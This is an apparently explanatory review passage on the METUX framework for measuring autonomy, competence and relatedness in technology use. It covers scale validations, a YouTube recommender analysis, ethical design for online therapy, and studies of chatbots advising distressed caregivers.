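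Need satisfaction was only weakly related to how often people used the products. This supports the METUX model's claim that heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. It is hard to reconcile with the model's claim that satisfying needs makes people engage, unless engagement means something other than frequent use.

### Cause and change over time

The pilot, the Bergen study and the 2023 validation all relied on self-reports collected at a single point in time. Someone who likes Facebook may rate it highly on every question, which would produce correlations between need satisfaction and overall satisfaction even if neither caused the other. The 2023 team acknowledges this possibility and notes that its samples contained only current users, which excluded anyone who had given up TikTok in frustration.

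The life scale also relies on people to judge how a technology has affected them, which is difficult. A student who has used TikTok since she was twelve can't easily say how connected she would feel without it. In 2018, Peters and colleagues suggested measuring general need satisfaction before people start using a product and again after three, six and twelve months. With a comparison group, this would avoid relying on people's guesses. None of the METUX validations described here did this, and the 2023 team did not measure wellbeing separately from people's opinions of the products.

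*Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extended the questionnaires to students' use of AI tools, validating five scales based on the model. Work from outside the original team is helpful because METUX's three creators wrote both the first scales and the main revision, and Ryan was one of the two peer reviewers of *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*. A sound questionnaire is needed to find out whether an AI tool improves or harms students' lives, but validating one does not answer that question.

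### A shorter scale without spheres

*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* offers researchers an alternative to METUX for measuring the three needs in technology users. The scale has 12 items and is available in German and English. Four studies with 821 people in total tested it using a banking chatbot, an exoskeleton for factory work, a voice assistant in a virtual reality game and a rehabilitation robot.

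The scale has three items each for autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology itself. One kind of relatedness can rise while the other falls, as when someone grows attached to a companion robot and sees less of her friends. The developers left out whichever kind of relatedness did not apply, so they did not ask factory testers about their bond with an exoskeleton.

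For the chatbot, the correlations between the four scores and people's intention to use it ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. But these people had only watched a video of the chatbot, and their answers to different questions tended to correlate with each other. For example, those who reported more competence satisfaction also tended to rate the chatbot as more human-like, with a correlation of 0.60. The developers had not expected this and suggest it may be partly because people answered all the questions in one sitting.

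The questionnaire's developers also checked whether the autonomy and competence items work the same way across technologies. The items were related to the underlying needs about equally strongly for the chatbot, the exoskeleton and the voice assistant, so researchers can compare correlations across products. The developers did not establish the stricter equivalence needed to compare average scores and say that one product supports autonomy better than another.

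The main attraction of the 12-item scale is that it is short. A researcher who used all four revised TENS scales with a single task would have to ask 66 questions, which is a lot after a short laboratory session. Unlike the 12-item scale, the TENS scales measure frustration as well as satisfaction, as do the thirteen-need scales by Huang and colleagues, and they cover life beyond the product. On the 12-item scale, a person who felt capable and free with a voice assistant, but resented how much of her evening it took up, could give the assistant the highest score.

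## Case analyses of AI systems

By the end of the 2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies had published more than 70 sets of ethical principles for AI, and respect for human autonomy was a common theme. Engineers who wanted to apply that principle had little research to draw on. In 2019, Calvo and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for "autonomy" and found that 90 of the 100 most cited papers were about the autonomy of machines. Engineers had long assumed that productivity benefits people, and automation raises productivity by removing the need for human intervention.

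Calvo, Peters and Ryan wrote their 2020 chapter with the philosopher Karina Vold to show how METUX could help designers and ethicists examine AI's effects on users' autonomy. SDT gave them a definition of autonomy and ways to measure it, and the spheres gave them a way to separate effects that contradict each other. They leave competence and relatedness aside, although they point out that popular fears about AI involve all three needs, since people worry that it will take their jobs, take over the world and replace human company.

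### A working definition and three claims

The chapter's working definition of autonomy has three parts. Someone using a technology is autonomous if she acts willingly and endorses what she is doing, is free of pressure and compulsion, and nobody is deceiving or deliberately misinforming her. The pressure can be internal, as when people keep checking social media for fear of missing out. The first two parts come from SDT. The third draws more on philosophers such as Kant, who considered deception and manipulation illegitimate restrictions on autonomy. Calvo and colleagues say the definition is incomplete but good enough to start with.

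They argue that algorithms often represent the interests of third parties, so people are wrong to treat them as impartial extensions of their own judgement. They also argue that designers have an ethical duty to support autonomy, and that anyone analysing that support has to look at all six spheres.

The first claim rests on YouTube's business model. The company sells its users' attention to advertisers, so it gains from whatever keeps people watching, including methods that manipulate them. The claim does not depend on anyone having intended harm, which would be hard to prove. But engineers have to define an algorithm's goal mathematically, so anyone who knows that the goal is to maximise engagement can ask how pursuing it is likely to affect users.

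### YouTube, sphere by sphere

Calvo and colleagues apply the spheres to YouTube's recommender, which chooses the videos to suggest. (Calvo and Peters disclosed that Google, which owns YouTube, had paid them for training in wellbeing-supportive design.) They imagine a user who likes a slightly racist video. YouTube then shows him more of them, some more explicit, because extreme headlines hold people's attention. The videos have thousands of likes, but only because YouTube has shown them mainly to people likely to approve. He concludes that a marginal view is common. He may even post such a video himself, although he would never hand out racist flyers on a busy street, where anyone might take one.

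The chapter gives no figures for how often this happens, and later evidence suggests it is uncommon. A 2023 study by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Viewers of extremist channels were mostly people who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and non-subscribers rarely saw the channels recommended. However, YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, so the data cannot show what happened before then.

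Most of the chapter's analysis doesn't depend on radicalisation:

| Sphere | How YouTube supports autonomy | How YouTube compromises it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Most people choose it freely, for entertainment or learning | Its market dominance may pressure people who publish videos to use it |
| Interface | Viewers can jump back ten seconds or skip an ad | Videos autoplay by default, and viewers must watch the start of each ad |
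| Task | Searching, liking and subscribing let users shape what they see | Clickbait misleads them, and recommendations narrow their options |
| Behaviour | People can teach themselves, or publish as work or a hobby | Efforts to increase engagement encourage overuse, and some educational videos mislead |
| Life | Some people earn a living or take up a lasting yoga practice | Some videos promote dangerous behaviour, and some users become radicalised |
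| Society | People find others like themselves and organise | Disinformation spreads quickly and can influence politics |

The behaviour sphere includes a problem that a test of the interface would not detect. A student opens YouTube to watch a lecture, notices a recommended video and forgets about the lecture. Every control works and she chooses each click, but she does not do what she set out to do.

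Restrictions don't always reduce autonomy. Calvo and colleagues point out that a viewer may not mind having to watch an ad if it keeps the videos free.

The YouTube analysis lists possible effects but doesn't estimate how common or serious each one is. The METUX questionnaires already existed, but nobody gave them to YouTube users for the chapter. The analysis also doesn't weigh one person's new career against another effect it mentions, a vulnerable teenager's easy access to pro-anorexia videos.

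In the society sphere, the meaning of "autonomy" starts to change. Calvo and colleagues write that fake news may threaten national autonomy, and that parents' autonomy suffers when a technology harms their child. These may be real harms, but a nation can't report whether it is acting willingly, so the chapter has moved away from the psychological need that METUX was built to measure.

### Feeling autonomous while being misled

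The user with the racist feed raises a more serious difficulty. Calvo and colleagues accept that someone unaware of the bias is likely to feel highly autonomous. He picked every video himself and enjoyed them, so he could truthfully give YouTube the highest score for autonomy on a METUX questionnaire, and his answers would make successful manipulation look like good design.

The third part of the working definition is meant to deal with such cases. If the feed misrepresents what other people think, it can violate the user's autonomy no matter how free he feels. The chapter also draws on the idea that people act autonomously when they would endorse their actions on reflection. If the user had known how YouTube selected his videos, he might have given more weight to other views.

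This is a reasonable answer, but the definition mentions deception and deliberate misinformation, and according to the chapter, YouTube's developers probably did not mean to fuel radicalisation. Every video in the feed could also be honest and the selection still misleading. To cover that case, the definition would have to include unintended misleading effects. Someone would then have to decide how much selection is too much, since no site can show every video it has.

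The other problem is measurement. People's feelings can be evidence for the first two parts of the definition, but checking the third requires evidence about the system, such as what it showed people and what it left out. Researchers could also explain the selection to a random half of users, then ask everyone how willingly they use the site. If the informed half reported using it much less willingly, that would suggest the others felt autonomous partly because they didn't know about the selection.

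In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) treat the sense of autonomy as fallible and distinct from autonomy itself, though still worth promoting. Their account of autonomy includes people's capacity to govern themselves, their use of that capacity, self-respect and respect from others. Autonomy also requires money, information and other resources. Laitinen and Sahlgren think a person loses autonomy by willingly deferring to someone else instead of forming a judgement. SDT researchers would disagree in many cases, because they count willing dependence as autonomous. A patient who gladly lets an app make all her health decisions could therefore be autonomous according to SDT but not on their account, and a questionnaire cannot settle which is right.

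Autonomy also covers at least two separate concerns. One is whether people's values and beliefs are their own, which manipulation threatens. The other is whether they can act on those values, which requires real options and some control. These concerns need different remedies. A rule against hidden persuasion doesn't help a driver who can't take back control of an automated car. That driver needs an override button, which wouldn't help someone whose preferences a recommender has already shaped. The spheres don't separate the two concerns, since the chapter's analysis places both a narrow choice of videos and a distorted picture of public opinion in YouTube's task sphere.

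Engineers have several measures of an algorithm's fairness, each open to dispute, but no comparable measures for deciding which of two designs better protects autonomy. The METUX questionnaires partly fill this gap. Researchers can use them to compare how autonomous people feel with each design, but not to find out whether either design has changed what people value. *Asking the right questions* (2025) instead offers diagnostic questions that link design choices to different dimensions of autonomy, and a scheme for dividing responsibility for the answers within an organisation. These questions may help a team notice a problem, but they don't produce a score.

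People can also feel more competent than they are. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool helped students give concrete and relevant feedback on each other's work. When the researchers took the tool away, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The students might well have rated themselves as highly capable while using the tool, so finding out whether they had learned anything required testing them without it.

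### Online therapy and the responsible design process

A second case study relies less on how users feel. In *Responsible AI*, Peters, Vold and colleagues (2020) wanted to help engineers turn broad ethical principles into design decisions. They added work on wellbeing and on ethics to each phase of a standard design process, in which a team researches users' lives, draws insights from the data, generates ideas, and builds and tests prototypes. They also added a phase for evaluating the product once people are using it. They kept wellbeing separate from ethics because psychologists already have tested methods for studying wellbeing, whereas questions of fairness or democratic participation need other methods.

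For example, a team might look for possible biases and psychological harms when it analyses its interviews, then ask a range of people to imagine the possible consequences of each prototype. It would record its decisions and the reasons for them. The process can't guarantee a harmless product, but the record would let the public see why the team accepted a trade-off.

The paper also extends the spheres from psychological needs to any ethical value. At the interface, a team might ask whether the design excludes people with disabilities or people from other cultures. In the task sphere, it might ask whether recording meals in a fitness app could contribute to an eating disorder. The society sphere now includes animals and the environment.

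A health technology company had commissioned the researchers to examine ethical problems in text-based online therapy for depression and anxiety. Human therapists gave the treatment, and software was supposed to use data from the sessions to make them more effective. The researchers reviewed the literature, drawing on their backgrounds in design, engineering, psychology and philosophy, and made ten recommendations. Three of them show the range:

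- Be open about how the service uses mental health data, and store it securely. The more a company knows about someone, the better it can target messages to influence them. Clients should be able to decide when the service shares their data and with whom.
- Don't let reliance on the technology erode important skills. A patient who always reflects on her moods with an app may struggle when the battery dies, and a therapist who relies on software to identify problems may do worse face to face.
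- Consider everyone the technology affects. To train an algorithm, for instance, an employee may have to read and label distressing therapy sessions, and may need training in how to cope.

Peters and colleagues say the spheres guided their search for problems, but they arrange the results under five ethical principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), justice, and explicability (making a system understandable and accountable). The first four come from medical ethics. None of the ten recommendations mentions a sphere, so it's hard to tell what the spheres contributed.

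The paper doesn't show that METUX was needed to find either problem, because it has no analysis by principles alone for comparison. A team that took "avoid harm" seriously might have noticed both the employee who labels the sessions and the patient's loss of the ability to reflect. Both are easy to assign to spheres afterwards. The employee belongs in society because he isn't a user, and the patient's loss belongs in the life sphere because it could affect her whole life. The paper's strongest argument for the spheres is still the compulsive game, because a team guided only by respect for autonomy would have no prompt to consider play and the player's life separately.

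The analysis also took place before the company combined it with its own user research. It shows that experts can use the process to produce sensible advice, but not whether the company followed that advice or whether patients benefited.

### Chatbots and generative AI

Therapy software has since changed a good deal, and many people now take their problems directly to a chatbot. Few researchers appear to have applied METUX to these systems, though more have cited it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the 2020 chapter among its references, and Buijsman and colleagues cite it for the psychological need to feel autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren mention it as a similar analysis of different levels of technology experience. These citations show that the chapter has reached people who work on AI ethics and safety, but they are not tests of the framework.

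Much of the new work on chatbots draws on the three needs. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps couples talk about personal matters. Its designers supported autonomy by offering options and letting the couple control the pace, so the chatbot moves on only when they call on it. Calvo gave the opening talk for a tutorial on health chatbots that use data from phones and wearable sensors. *Designing Mobile and Wearable Sensor-Fused Conversational Agents for Health and Wellbeing* (2026), which describes the tutorial, recommends asking users whether they would like to see some low-effort options for the day instead of telling them they must walk now.

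The spheres could help answer questions raised by studies of users. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), students who generally felt less connected to others reported greater relatedness benefits from AI chatbots. The researchers warn against concluding that chatbots can replace relationships with classmates and teachers. A student might feel less alone during a conversation (the task sphere) and still see less of other people over the term (the life sphere). The young adults surveyed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) linked dependence on chatbots to a decline in their own abilities. If the chatbot makes them feel capable while they use it, this is also a conflict between spheres.

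Two studies from 2026 went further and used METUX questionnaires. One was the validation with Chinese students who used AI tools. The other, *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), tested how language models advise people in distress. A model, rather than human participants, played seven caregivers with different personalities, each of whom had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each caregiver talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 28 conversations in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, then read the conversations and filled in the METUX life scale.

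The researchers subtracted need frustration from need satisfaction and averaged the result over the three needs, so the highest possible score was 6. DeepSeek scored 4.16, Claude 4.14, GPT-4.1 3.52 and Mistral 1.73. Mistral did worst on all three needs. The need scores differed between the advisers, but ratings of the caregivers' stress and emotions showed no reliable difference. The study had only seven caregivers, so it could easily have missed a difference in emotions.

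It is doubtful that these were scores for the life sphere, because the scale asks how a technology has affected someone's life, and a simulated caregiver has no life beyond the conversation. The task or behaviour scale would have fitted better. GPT-5.4 was also the only judge, so nobody could compare its need ratings with another judge's, and it comes from the same company as one of the advisers. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that problem and say that a model's ratings do not measure human feelings. All four advisers date from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

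The study's main finding came from counting words and coding what the advisers did. All four wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the caregivers, averaging roughly 280 to 590 words per reply. They also tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation. People in acute distress can take in very little at once, so long replies may be a serious fault. Yet Claude, whose replies averaged 354 words, scored 5.86 out of 7 for satisfying the need for competence, the highest score on any need. A developer who looked only at the METUX scores could have missed the problem. Real caregivers might have rated those replies differently, especially if researchers had asked them again some weeks after the diagnosis.
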